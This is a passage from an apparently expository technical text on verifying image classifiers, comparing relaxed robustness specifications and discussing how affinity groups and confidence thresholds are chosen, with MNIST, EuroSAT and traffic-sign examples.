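| Every score changes by less than 1 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Relaxed, threshold 80% | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Strong, confidence stays above 40% | Fails | Fails | Passes |
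| Smooth, change below 40 points | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Global rule, one answer above 80% | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Global rule, both answers above 80% | Passes | Passes | Passes |

On the first copy, the network fails local robustness but satisfies five of the other requirements. The failure is a false alarm if the copy really shows a jaguar, but if it still shows a leopard, the network has made a sensitivity error that those five requirements allow. The scores are identical in both cases, so no rule based only on the scores can distinguish the two.

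The third copy is an invariance error, and it passes every test whatever the thresholds, because each requirement only compares the network's outputs with one another, and here they don't change. Strong robustness and smoothness can detect a network whose confidence falls as the picture turns into a jaguar, but not one that remains confident. The redrawn MNIST digits posed the same problem. The answer never changes inside a certified ball, so relaxed top-K, affinity and relaxed robustness all hold there automatically, regardless of what a person sees.

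An abstaining classifier would also answer "leopard" for the third copy if a lead of 2 were large enough for the radius. Reporting both top labels would make the answer correct, but only because the approved group happens to contain the true class.

### Where the labels and thresholds come from

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) distinguishes domain-specific properties, which depend on the presumed meaning of the data, from geometric properties, which do not. Affinity groups depend partly on this meaning, so someone who knows the domain has to supply it.

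For EuroSAT, Leino and Fredrikson chose the groups after looking at images that the one-label network could not certify. They also had independent evidence, such as a river and a highway that look almost the same at 64 by 64 pixels. But choosing groups from a network's failures may excuse errors that a better network would avoid. The groups also apply to whole classes, even though only some images are ambiguous. A blurred river may pass for a highway, but this does not justify accepting "highway" for a clear image of a river.

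Afzal and colleagues let the user choose which classes to group together, and their own examples show how much this choice matters. In one illustration, they do not allow a 4 to become a 9, so they count an altered 4 as a failure. In their experiments, they group 4 and 9 together, so the same image would not count as a failure. The earlier method, which gets acceptable labels from a set of other networks, treats each image separately, but it missed most of the false positives that people found.

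Visual similarity and harmlessness are also different reasons for accepting a label. Speed limit signs for 80 and 120 km/h look alike, but a car that confuses them is dangerous. Grouping two labels requires evidence that the true class is uncertain if the reason is visual similarity, or evidence about the consequences of a mistake if the reason is that the mistake is tolerable.

Confidence thresholds have even less connection to the domain. Afzal and colleagues required an original confidence of 57.5% for strong robustness because that was the average across their test images. No MNIST image reached this threshold, so every MNIST problem passed automatically, and they repeated the test with a threshold of 22%. The smallest lead that Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen calculate also depends only on the network and the permitted change. It guarantees little in practice if few real inputs have a lead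 that large.

Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that a network with low confidence everywhere passes automatically, and they leave the accuracy of confidence scores to research on calibration. In a calibrated network, answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Calibration would help justify a threshold for ordinary inputs, but it holds on average over the data, so it doesn't establish that the network becomes uncertain wherever the true class changes inside a ball.

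A confidence threshold is easier to defend if the system uses it to decide which answers to act on. Athavale and colleagues suggest their symmetric rule for systems that send uncertain cases to a person or postpone the decision. An engineer could then set κ to the confidence below which the system hands over a case, and measure on labelled data how often answers above κ are wrong. If the system acts on every answer, the guarantee leaves out uncertain mistakes that do as much harm as confident ones.
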